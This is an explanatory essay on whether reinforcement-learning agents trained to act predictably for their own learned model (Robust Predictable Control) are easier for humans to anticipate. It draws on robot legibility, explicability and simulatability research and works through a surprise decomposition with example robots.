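# Whether behaviour that is easy for an agent's learned model to predict is easy for humans to anticipate

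## Agents rewarded for doing what their own model predicts

A self-predictable policy is a way of acting that an artificial agent learns alongside a model of its own future. During training, the agent earns reward for doing its task and loses some whenever its situation develops in a way the model did not predict. The agent gradually learns to behave in ways the model can predict. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021), by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, introduced one such method, RPC, and tested it on simulated robots and cars.

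Such agents are relevant to AI safety because people who oversee an agent want to know beforehand what it will do, and regular behaviour should be easier to foresee than irregular behaviour. But the agent's model predicts using features it learned for itself, and nothing in the training tests whether a person would pick out the same features or find the resulting behaviour regular.

### Policies, latent states and surprise

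Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward, which measures progress on the task. The agent chooses actions using its policy, usually a neural network, which Zhu (2026) defines in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* as a mapping from the agent's observations and actions so far to a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task). Later rewards usually count for less; with a discount γ of 0.99, each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's weight. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this as a 1% chance that the episode ends at every step, which makes the average episode about 100 steps long.

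Most of what an agent observes is useless for choosing an action. In an example from the same paper, a lane-keeping system may receive millions of bits of camera data but need only a few bits about how the car is positioned in its lane. Many agents therefore contain an encoder, a network that turns the observation into a short list of numbers called the latent state, z. Another network, the latent dynamics model, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. It predicts the agent's own summary of the world, so its predictions omit whatever the summary omits. Zhu warns against confusing the latent state with the true state of the environment, because the agent constructs the latent state from its observations and the two need not correspond one-to-one.

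Surprise measures how badly a prediction went, so a surprise figure means little without knowing whose predictions it is based on. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% chance that a cleaning robot will turn left at a doorway and a 10% chance that it will turn right. A left turn then carries 0.15 bits of surprise and a right turn 3.3 bits. If the robot turns left nine times in ten, the average is 0.47 bits per doorway. For the same turns, an onlooker who gives 50% to each side has 1 bit of surprise at every doorway.

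### Paying for information

RPC starts by limiting how much information the agent can take in. The agent must maximise its expected return while keeping the mutual information between its whole sequence of observations and its whole sequence of latent states below a fixed limit C per episode. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. With a high limit the agent can react to every detail it sees, but with a limit near zero it has to act almost blind.

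Mutual information is hard to compute for neural networks, so Eysenbach and colleagues bound it from above. For each latent state z, the bound compares the probability the encoder assigns after processing the observation s, φ(z | s), with the probability under a "prior", a guess made without that observation. Any prior gives a valid bound, and a better guess gives a tighter one. Earlier methods for limiting information in reinforcement learning used the same fixed bell curve as the prior at every step, which ignored everything earlier in the episode. RPC instead uses its latent dynamics model, m(z′ | z, a), which gives the probability of the next latent state z′ given the current latent state z and the action a. It keeps the bell curve only for the first latent state of an episode, which has no past to predict it from.

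The limit then turns into a change in the reward. At each step the agent receives

r + λ (log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′))

where r is the ordinary task reward, s′ is the new observation, z′ is the latent state the encoder makes of it, and λ is the price of a bit. The paper describes the two logarithms as a payment and a refund: the agent pays for the bits it takes from the observation and gets back those its model had already predicted.

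As a simplified example, suppose the latent state can take eight values, and the encoder identifies one of them with certainty from the new observation. Compared with a blind guess of one in eight, the observation supplies 3 bits. If the latent dynamics model had already given that value a probability of one half, 2 of those bits were available before the observation arrived, and the agent loses reward only for the remaining 1 bit. With a penalty of 0.5 reward points per bit, a step that earned 1 point on the task is worth 0.5.

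The real encoder, unlike this one, outputs a bell curve over latent states, and the wider the curve, the less information the agent takes from the observation. The penalty at each step, averaged over the encoder's random draws, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the model's prediction, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The penalty is zero when the observation adds nothing to the prediction. Training sets λ automatically, raising it when the agent uses more bits than its limit allows and lowering it when the agent uses fewer.

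RPC trains the encoder, the latent dynamics model and the policy on this one objective. Most model-based methods train the model to fit the agent's experience, but RPC also trains the agent to act so that its experience fits the model. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the Dreamer agent, had earlier used a similar information penalty to train the model, whereas RPC includes the penalty in the policy's reward. Aligned Latent Models, a later method from *Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022), also trains all three parts on a single objective.

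### Two ways to lower the bill

An agent under this reward can save bits by changing its features or its behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot passes a junction on every trip. A signal there shows at random whether the left or the right corridor is open, and a screen next to it shows one of four advertisements, also at random. If the robot's latent state records both, each pass uses 3 bits, because no model can predict either one. An encoder that drops the advertisement reduces this to 1 bit without changing the robot's movements. A longer route that avoids the junction reduces it to zero, but changes the robot's behaviour. At 0.5 points per bit, dropping the advertisement gains the robot a full point and loses it nothing. Taking the detour then gains half a point, which raises the total reward only if the longer route loses less than that.

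A lower total number of bits does not necessarily mean that the agent's behaviour is simpler, because some of the reduction may come from changes in the encoder alone. The total is not enough to tell which kind of reduction occurred.

The extreme case of saving through features is an encoder that gives the same output for every observation. Zhu points out that this makes prediction perfect but gives the agent no information about what it observes. In RPC the task reward guards against this, because a policy that receives a constant input cannot respond to what happens and will usually score badly. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) treats this as a general tension between keeping enough of the signal in a latent state for it to be useful and keeping that state predictable from its own past.

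Eysenbach and colleagues found that agents used fewer coordinates of their latent state when they had fewer bits per observation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, an agent without an information limit used all 50 coordinates, an agent with 10 bits per observation used 10, and an agent with 0.3 bits used 2. They also found that the agent took more bits from the observations that mattered most for later reward.

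### What the compressed agents did

The first experiments measured how much return an agent can get from a given number of bits, on four standard control tasks and two tasks in which the agent had to work from images. On Walker, a simulated two-legged walking robot, with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC reached a return of 3,562. A competing method that combined an information limit with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, reached 1,978. Two others that compressed each observation separately reached around 530. The gap between 3,562 and 530 is good evidence that predicting the next latent state helps an agent get more return from a small number of bits.

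The paper lists the lower reward that compression brings on the training task as its main limitation, and calls it "likely irreconcilable". *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern when an agent's actions are compressed instead of its latent states. The version with a learned predictor earned less return than the paper's best method but generally more return per bit.

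The driving experiments show how saving bits changes visible behaviour. In the first, the agent earned reward for driving as fast as possible without a collision, and it could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Early agents crashed so often that the researchers added a penalty of 50 points per crash. Compressed agents overtook fewer cars, but they overtook more when they could use more bits. Overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are, and the agent has to use bits to get it.

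The second driving task blocked overtaking and used a reward shaped to encourage aggressive driving. Bits used per observation rose whenever another car was within 15 metres. The compressed agent, limited to 0.1 bits, kept a following distance of more than 30 metres and so avoided the situations that used more bits. A human passenger would probably call this careful driving, though nobody had specified care as a goal.

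A walking robot changed its gait in a way that is harder to describe in everyday words. The agent needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground, and the compressed version took longer strides, which reduced the number of footfalls. As on the road, the agent learned to behave so that fewer moments required many bits.

If the model can predict what the agent will observe, the agent should be able to act for a while without observations. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by deleting each observation at random, with a probability ranging from 0 to 1. At 1, the agent runs entirely on its own predictions (open-loop control). When an observation was missing, RPC substituted the latent state its model had predicted. They mainly compared it with ordinary agents that used a separately trained model to fill the gaps. None of the agents had trained with missing observations. On HalfCheetah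 and Walker, all the methods did about equally well with every observation present, but RPC maintained a higher return when a larger share was missing. This is the most direct experimental evidence in the paper that the agent's behaviour and its model fit each other, because the agent had to act on the model's predictions in place of the missing observations.

The learned latent states also worked as commands. The researchers trained an agent to push an object to a target, then gave it one or two latent states, which the model extended into whole sequences of actions. On three new tasks, including opening a drawer, searching over these commands gave much faster learning than training from scratch, although training from scratch eventually did better on the hardest task. In tests on a four-legged robot, the compressed agents coped better with heavier bodies, more slippery ground and deliberately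 corrupted observations.

### What the lemmas guarantee

The paper supports the missing-observation result by proving a bound on the return lost when the agent acts without observations. The reactive policy is the agent acting on its observations, and the open-loop policy is the same agent acting only on predicted latent states. The open-loop policy's expected return is at most R_max√(C/2) lower, where R_max is the largest return any run can achieve and C is the information allowance per episode. The proof shows that the divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole runs equals the total information counted against this allowance. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probabilities under two distributions can differ when their divergence is small.

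A bound of this form is only useful when √(C/2) is below 1. If returns cannot be negative, no policy can lose more than R_max, so the lemma excludes nothing when C is 2 or more. C is in nats because this form of Pinsker's inequality uses natural logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. C is also a total over the discounted episode. The paper's appendix multiplies it by 1 − γ to get an average per step, which at γ = 0.99 has to stay below 0.02 nats, or about 0.029 bits.

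The Walker agents were allowed 0.3 bits per observation, roughly ten times too many for the lemma's guarantee to be useful. An agent that reaches this limit uses 0.208 nats per step and about 20.8 nats per episode. Since √(20.8/2) is about 3.2, the lemma guarantees only that acting without observations lowers the agent's return by no more than 3.2 times R_max, the highest return possible. (If the paper's "bits" are really nats, which its formulas leave open, the figure rises to 3.9.) Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of R_max would require a limit of around 0.0003 bits per step, a thousandth of the Walker agents' limit. The missing-observation experiments were also outside the useful range, with limits of 0.1 bits on HalfCheetah and 3 bits on Walker.

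Another lemma shows that the training objective, with the logarithm of the reward in place of the reward, is a lower bound on the open-loop return. This bound always guarantees some return, but the guarantee shrinks exponentially as the agent uses more information. At 20.8 nats per episode, it is about a billionth of the return the agent gets when it can observe its surroundings. The last lemma, on generalisation, shows that the less information the agent is allowed, the less likely its return on one randomly drawn version of a task is to differ much from its average over all versions.

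The experimental results still stand, because agents often do far better than a worst-case bound requires, and RPC's agents did. But the evidence that they are robust at realistic allowances comes from a handful of simulated tasks, and the mathematics explains the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

### From "easier to model" to easier to audit

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Its advice is mostly about keeping good logs, but someone still has to judge whether the agent should have taken the logged actions, and that is much easier for a person who had some expectation to compare them with.

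Rewarding an agent for doing what its own model predicts may make it easier for people to anticipate. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) observe in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to be predictable and often pushes it to randomise its actions to explore, which makes its path hard for people to predict. An agent that keeps to situations its model can foresee should repeat itself more. An auditor who has watched ten of its runs would then know more about what to expect in the eleventh, and would more easily notice a departure from routine. An agent that responds to two features of its surroundings should also be quicker to test than one that responds to fifty, provided the auditor can identify those two features.

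Other papers expressed versions of this hope before and after RPC. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, suggested that simplifying a reinforcement-learning system's state space might help people understand its decisions as well as speed up its learning. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) went further and argued that developers should put predictability ahead of performance because it is so important for trust, control and safety.

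The RPC paper makes the narrower claim that an agent which minimises bits will prefer states with easily predicted dynamics, so that its behaviour "will be easier to model". The only predictor in the experiments was the agent's own latent dynamics model, which was trained on the same objective as the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues measured returns, bits, overtaken cars and following distances. They did not ask people to forecast what an agent would do next. Nor did they train an independent predictor on the agents' behaviour, which would have been a natural intermediate step. The conference version of the paper lists planning with learned models and energy-efficient control as future uses, but not human oversight, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving that untested.

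Concluding that people can easily anticipate behaviour because an agent's model can predict it requires an extra assumption, and the driving results make that assumption look safer than it is. Close traffic is hard for both neural networks and human drivers to predict, so an agent that avoids it becomes easier for both to predict. The walking robot's longer stride reduces the information its model needs about footfalls, but it is unclear whether it helps an onlooker anticipate the robot's movements. Saanum and colleagues also note that, in their own action-compressing method, a sufficiently sophisticated sequence model could learn to predict complex sequences of actions, so high compressibility would no longer indicate simple behaviour.

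Some later training methods tie an agent's behaviour to something people can read. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains language models so that their behaviour agrees with their descriptions of themselves. RPC instead ties behaviour to a list of numbers that only the agent uses. Even when researchers simplify a policy for human readers, they tend to leave testing with people until last. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts policies into small decision trees, measures their interpretability by proxies such as the number of leaves, and leaves controlled user studies to future work.

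## What it means for a person to anticipate an agent

Testing whether people can anticipate a self-predictable policy requires deciding what they should be able to foresee. Suppose a man watches a woman reach across a table where the salt and pepper are side by side. If he knows she wants the salt, he expects her to reach straight for it. If he doesn't know, he can learn little from a straight reach until her hand has almost arrived, because a reach for the pepper would look nearly the same. She could make her aim obvious sooner by swinging her hand wide, away from the pepper, but that movement would seem odd to someone who already knew she wanted the salt.

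*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines predictability and legibility separately. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. It is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Earlier work had often treated legibility as an effect of predictability, but when a robot reaches for an object on a table, increasing one can reduce the other.

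An overseer may also want to make sense of a plan after seeing it (explicability), work out an agent's action from a description of its policy (simulatability), or foresee the agent's rare failures.

### An observer who expects efficiency

Both of the 2013 definitions depend on what the observer expects. Dragan and colleagues modelled these expectations with the principle of rational action from psychology, which holds that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, given the situation. Infants show surprise when an action does not fit its apparent goal, and the principle also applies to how people see robots. Observers can use it to infer a goal from an action or to predict an action from a goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the example of someone who sees beans going into a grinder and infers that the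 goal is coffee, while someone who already knows the goal expects the beans to go into the grinder.

The model expresses efficiency as a cost, C, which gives every possible path ξ a number, lower for more efficient paths. C stands for what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, which may differ from what the robot actually minimises. The predictability score is

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

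so it falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost rises. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, derives the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the only known fact about the observer is the average cost they expect. Many probability distributions over paths have that average, and the one that assumes least beyond it gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−λC), where λ is a constant that C can absorb. Small inefficiencies are then slightly unlikely instead of impossible.

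Under this model, the observer's surprise at a path (in nats) is the path's cost plus a constant that depends on all the paths the robot could have taken to the goal. The score leaves out the constant, so it can rank paths to the same goal but is not a probability.

Legibility uses the same cost in the other direction. When the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer judges each possible goal G by how efficient the movement so far would be as part of a trip to G:

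P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here C[ξ_S→Q] is the cost so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, V_G(S) is the same from the start, and P(G) is the goal's probability before any movement. (The formula is an approximation that avoids adding up every possible path.) The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the duration T of the movement:

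legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t), for example T − t, is larger near the start, so early recognition counts for more.

At the table, suppose the observer expects her to minimise the length of her reach, and the salt and pepper are each 10 units from her hand and about 3 units apart. Halfway along a straight reach for the salt, her hand is 5 units from the salt and 5.5 from the pepper. Passing through this point adds nothing to a reach for the salt and 0.5 units to a reach for the pepper, so an observer who started with even odds now thinks there is a 62% chance that she wants the salt. If she swings wide, her hand after 5 units might be 5.2 units from the salt and 6.2 from the pepper. The detour is then 0.2 units if she wants the salt and 1.2 if she wants the pepper, and the chance that she wants the salt is 73%. The wider path makes the whole reach 10.2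 units long instead of 10, which lowers its predictability score by 18%.

Dragan's thesis also defines consistent motion, in which similar problems lead to similar paths. A planner can achieve this without taking any observer into account, and people may still not expect the paths it chooses. Training a self-predictable policy encourages something close to consistency but gives the agent no information about C.

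### The experiment with HERB

Dragan and colleagues then tested whether people's judgements matched the formulas. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a character reaching for one of two objects standing close together. The character was a dot on a screen (the "point robot"), a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human. Each character had two paths, one scoring higher for predictability and the other for legibility. For HERB, the predictable path scored 0.54 for predictability and the legible path scored 0.42. For legibility, they scored 0.63 and 0.67 respectively. The researchers kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both videos, and cropped out the human's head so that gaze would not reveal the goal.

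To measure expectation, they showed people the starting position and asked them to imagine and draw the path the character would take to its goal. They then played the video and asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well it matched the path they had expected. Each person rated both paths for a single character. A separate group took the legibility test, in which they stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

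The legible paths helped people identify the goal. They averaged 6.75 on a score combining speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and an expected 2.5 from random guessing. The predictable paths matched expectations better overall, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically significant but small, with the choice of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in each measure.

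The results for expectation differed a lot between characters. People expected the dot to move in a straight line, and rated its predictable path higher (p < .001). They mostly drew straight lines for the human as well, and Dragan and Srinivasa count the human as a second confirmation. But after correcting for multiple comparisons, they report a p-value of 0.28 for the human, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Dragan's thesis repeats it. This could be a misprint of 0.028, but with the p-value as printed, the ratings do not establish a difference for the human, and only the drawings support one.

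The prediction failed for HERB. People rated the legible path as matching their expectations at least as well as the supposedly predictable one, and their drawings were split between straight lines and curves like the legible path. The researchers then asked five people with no technical background how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. Two expected the hand to come in from the right, one because the hand looked big enough to knock over the other object, and one because they thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

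Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the cost they had assumed was not the one people had in mind, and that each person had a different one. The formula exp(−C) describes how expectation falls as cost rises, but using it requires knowing C. Assuming that people expect short, direct paths worked well for a dot, which has no body, but poorly for HERB, whose reach, grip and joints people had to imagine. The simulated walking robots in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments are more like HERB than the dot, so a formula for what observers expect of them would also need to be checked against real people.

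Disagreement between people also limits how well a single observer model can measure surprise. If five people are each certain of a different path, a model that pools them gives each path a probability of one fifth, so each path has a surprise of 2.3 bits. But whichever of these paths the agent takes would completely surprise four of the people and not surprise the fifth at all.

### Making sense of behaviour afterwards

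*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) introduces explicability with the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may take the least effort if the robot can hardly move around the room, but an onlooker who doesn't know this will find it baffling. In the paper's method, people label each action with the task it seems to serve, and the explicability score is the share of actions that have a label. A robot that drives to a neighbouring square and straight back gets a lower score, because people can't say what the return trip is for.

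Researchers define explicability and predictability differently. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) object that an observer can label an action without having expected it. They define explicability as how closely behaviour matches the observer's expectations for a known goal, which is close to what Dragan and colleagues call predictability. Chakraborti and colleagues use predictability to mean how far the behaviour so far narrows down what can come next. If a robot can reach a door by several equally short routes, all of them are explicable, but an observer cannot tell which one it will take. A strange first move may leave only one way to continue, so the rest of the plan is easy to predict even though the plan as a whole is still strange.

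A later definition, from *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), is closer to the everyday idea of making sense of something. It assumes an observer who has several possible explanations of a robot's behaviour, such as "it is fetching coffee" and "it is fetching the mail", plus an "unknown" explanation under which every behaviour is equally likely. Explicability is the total probability the observer gives to the known explanations after watching the robot. Suppose the observer initially gives the unknown explanation a probability of 1%. If an odd path has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the known explanations and 1 in 100 under the unknown one, seeing that path raises the probability of the unknown explanation to about 50%.

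This also matters for legibility, because the 2013 formula assumes that the observer's list of goals is complete. Sreedharan and colleagues showed people an office robot that could not turn back, on a roundabout path from which it could no longer reach the mail. If coffee and mail were the only possible goals, the path would be strong evidence for coffee. But people had read in the instructions that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture also included a plant and a bin. Of 30 people, 27 answered that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. A second group saw a more ordinary path, and 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. Dragan and Srinivasa had found a similar limit with their robot's exaggerated reaches. Beyond a certain degree of exaggeration, people began to suspect that the robot was doing something else.

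For an auditor, the weakness of explicability is that people can find a plan sensible while being wrong about the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an agent can reinforce an observer's mistaken idea of it by continuing to choose plans that fit that idea.

### Working out the action from the policy

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a strict version of simulatability, in which a person takes the input and the model's parameters and works through every calculation in a reasonable time. The person can do this without watching the agent. Reading a whole model can take much more effort than using it once. A large decision tree, for example, is long, but each decision follows only one branch.

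*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a policy short enough to work through by hand. It controls a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The policy uses the car's position and velocity to score three actions (push left, do nothing, push right), and takes the one with the highest score. When the car is at rest at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. When the car is in the same place but drifting left at a speed of 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left.

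Anyone with a calculator can predict each of these actions correctly. Predicting how many times the car will swing before it gets out is much harder, because that also requires working out how the car moves after each push. A policy can therefore be easy to simulate one action at a time even when the resulting path is hard to foresee.

Because studies with people are expensive, Kohler and colleagues estimate simulatability from a policy's running time and its size in bytes. They first rewrite every policy as the same kind of plain step-by-step program. Running time approximates the effort of calculating one action, and size approximates the effort of reading the whole policy, but neither measures whether a reader would work out the correct action.

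The car's policy also uses inputs that people understand, whereas a self-predictable policy uses a latent state. One of Eysenbach and colleagues' running robots relied on only two latent coordinates. Predicting its actions could in principle take only a short calculation, but a person watching the robot couldn't tell what the two values were.

### Failures that averages hide

An auditor cares most about the agent's worst behaviour. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and recommend reporting rare and extreme behaviour alongside general measures of predictability.

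General measures such as accuracy and average surprise are not enough, because they can hide a failure to foresee rare behaviour. Suppose a robot lunges at someone in one run out of a thousand. An observer who always predicts a normal run is right 99.9% of the time but never foresees a lunge. Average surprise is only slightly better at exposing this problem. An observer who correctly gives the lunge a probability of 1 in 1,000 has an average surprise of 0.011 bits per run, compared with 0.020 bits for an observer who gives it 1 in 1,000,000. That gap of 0.009 bits would be easy to miss in a study with a few dozen participants, most of whom would never see a lunge.

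Even the better of these observers knows only how often the robot lunges, and an auditor would also want to know what makes it lunge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to this, called counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. In forward simulation, by contrast, the person predicts the output for an input as given. Counterfactual questions can cover situations that never came up in the recorded runs, although someone still has to think of the right questions.

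### How researchers measure anticipation

The simplest test is to show people several candidate paths and ask which one they expect. Dragan used it in a second follow-up with HERB, in which 16 people first watched the robot reach predictably for an object in a different place. When they then compared the two original videos, 70% chose the predictable path, which suggests that a little experience with a robot can change what people expect of it. The thesis reports this result as significant, with p = .0251, but the figures are inconsistent. Eleven out of 16 is 69%, and by chance alone at least 11 people would choose the predictable path about one time in ten.

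Choosing between two videos is also a weak test of anticipation. Someone who expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above would have to pick a path they had not expected. Asking people to draw the path first, as in the main experiment, avoids this but makes the answers harder to score.

Next-action accuracy is easier to score. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual procedure for testing explanations of AI models. Participants receive a description of the task, study examples of the model's outputs, and then predict its outputs on new examples. Their score is the share they get right. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use a similar task for reinforcement-learning agents. They convert a policy that plays Atari games into a readable form such as a decision tree, then show people the readable policy and a moment from the game and ask which action the agent would take. The readable policy uses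 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen, so people's answers may depend on how well those features are explained as well as on the tree.

An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. One of the agents that Qian and colleagues trained to play Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games. Anyone who noticed this could have predicted its next action perfectly without understanding anything else about the policy.

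Some researchers replace the human participants with language models, which are cheaper and faster. *ConSim* allows either. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can predict the output without using the explanation. If it does, a high score is no evidence that the explanation would help a person. Some research on robot motion uses no observer, human or artificial. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, still use the 2013 definitions, score their robots' legibility entirely by formula, and leave tests with people to future work.

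Pagliarani and colleagues propose a measure that keeps the mathematics but takes the expectations from people. It uses an observer model, p_H, which gives the probability of each path given the true goal g* and the context s. The predictability of a path with N steps is

M_pred = (1/N) log p_H(ξ | g*, s)

M_pred is the average log-likelihood per step, or the observer's average surprise with the sign reversed. If the model gives the four steps of a short path probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1, the surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 0 bits, and M_pred is −1 bit per step. Unlike a count of right and wrong guesses, M_pred is higher for an expectation that was nearly right than for one that was far off.

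To fit the observer model, researchers would ask people to demonstrate how the robot should move towards a known goal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning could turn these demonstrations into path probabilities. It keeps the exponential form of the 2013 model but estimates the cost function from the paths people choose. Researchers could then refine the model by letting people interrupt the robot and multiplying each path's probability by the estimated chance that nobody would interrupt it. Suppose the demonstrations make two paths equally likely, and people always let one continue but stop the other 60% of the time. After rescaling to sum to 100%, their probabilities become 71% and 29%.

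This would replace the guess about C that failed for HERB with evidence from people, but the evidence is indirect. People may not expect a robot to move the way they would choose for it to move. The participant who thought HERB would move one joint at a time expected it to be clumsier than a human, and might well have demonstrated a smooth, direct reach. Interruptions are ambiguous too, because people also stop movements that they saw coming but did not want. Pagliarani and colleagues describe both versions of the measure as proxies and call for checking them in new conditions against how accurately people anticipate the robot, how surprised they report being, and how often they intervene.

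## Why behaviour can be cheap for the model and surprising to a person

The hope that people will find a self-predictable policy easy to anticipate rests on two premises. The first is that an agent's behaviour is regular if its latent dynamics model predicts that behaviour well. The second is that people can easily predict regular behaviour. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that regular behaviour is predictable because an agent with the lowest possible entropy repeats the same path, so inference from its past runs can predict it without error.

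Regular behaviour is not always easy for people to anticipate, because someone who expects the wrong pattern can find perfectly regular behaviour more surprising than random behaviour. A low penalty in RPC also doesn't guarantee that behaviour is regular, since an agent that acts at random can have a penalty of zero.

### The two parts of an observer's surprise

Let P(x) be the probability that the agent does x on some occasion, and let Q(x) be the probability that the observer model gives to x. If x happens, the observer's surprise is log₂(1/Q(x)) bits. The average weights each possible surprise by how often the agent does x:

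expected surprise = Σ P(x) log₂(1/Q(x))

Since 1/Q(x) equals 1/P(x) times P(x)/Q(x), the logarithm splits in two:

Σ P(x) log₂(1/Q(x)) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the behaviour. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) defines entropy as the average surprise under the true probabilities, and shows that no code can report the outcomes in fewer bits on average. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and the observer model, which is the extra surprise caused by their mismatch. A person's expected surprise is therefore the entropy plus this divergence.

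An observer who expects behaviour x with probability Q(x), when its true probability is P(x), faces an average extra surprise of Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) bits. This is never negative. Because ln y is at most y − 1 for any positive y, Σ P(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) is at most Σ (Q(x) − P(x)), which is zero or less, and the extra surprise is the first sum with its sign reversed and converted to bits. It is zero only when the observer's probabilities are exactly right, and it has no upper limit. If the agent always does something the observer gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the extra surprise is about 10 bits each time, and at 1 in 1,000,000 it is about 20 bits.

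The same split works for a sequence of actions if P and Q are the probabilities of the next action given everything so far. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses a version for single sequences called regret, which is one predictor's total surprise minus another's. Regret against the true probabilities can be negative on a single sequence, because wrong probabilities can happen to fit that sequence better. Averaged over everything the agent might do, regret equals the extra surprise expected from the mismatch between P and Q.

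Making an agent more regular lowers the entropy, which is the least surprise any observer could have, however long they study the agent. But the extra surprise from the mismatch between people's expectations and the agent's behaviour can rise at the same time. If it rises by more than the entropy falls, people will find the more regular agent harder to anticipate.

### A regular robot and a random one

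Suppose two robots carry parcels between the same two rooms by any of four routes. Robot A repeats the four routes in a fixed order. Its observations include a trip counter, so its model predicts every trip exactly, with 0 bits of surprise. Robot B chooses at random, with a 70% chance of the shortest route and a 10% chance of each of the others. An onlooker assigns those same probabilities to either robot's next trip.

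The shortest route surprises this onlooker by 0.515 bits, and any other route by 3.322 bits. Robot A takes the shortest route on one trip in four, so its average is 0.25 × 0.515 + 0.75 × 3.322 = 2.62 bits per trip. Robot B's average is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits. The onlooker therefore finds Robot A, which is perfectly regular, almost twice as surprising as Robot B, which is random.

All of Robot A's 2.62 bits come from the mismatch between what the onlooker expects and what the robot does. The onlooker expects the shortest route too often, which accounts for 0.62 bits. The other 2 bits come from ignoring the order in which the robot takes the routes, because someone who knew only that it used all four equally often would still be surprised by 2 bits per trip. Jarne Ornia and colleagues mention a smaller case of the same kind. An agent that moves back and forth between two states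 has a path with almost no entropy, but someone who looks at a random moment is equally likely to find it in either state.

A third robot, C, which always takes the shortest route, is as regular as Robot A and much closer to what the onlooker expects.

| Average surprise per trip, in bits | Robot A (fixed cycle) | Robot B (random) | Robot C (always shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the behaviour | 0 | 1.36 | 0 |
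| Mismatch cost for the onlooker | 2.62 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Onlooker's total | 2.62 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| After learning how often the robot takes each route | 2 | 1.36 | 0 |
| After also learning the order | 0 | 1.36 | 0 |

A good model can predict both Robot A and Robot C perfectly, so RPC's penalty does not distinguish between them, and the task reward determines which one the agent resembles. If only distance matters, the agent should end up like Robot C. If the reward also depends on something the onlooker can't see, such as a cleaning schedule that closes three of the four corridors in rotation, the agent may end up like Robot A. The case for self-predictable policies is therefore stronger where the most rewarding behaviour is also what people would call efficient, although people's different expectations of HERB's reach show that they may not agree on which behaviour is efficient.

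### What changes when the observer learns

The comparison so far overstates how surprising Robot A is, because it assumes an observer who never learns. An observer who works out the cycle will no longer be surprised by Robot A, but Robot B will still produce 1.36 bits of surprise per trip however long anyone watches it.

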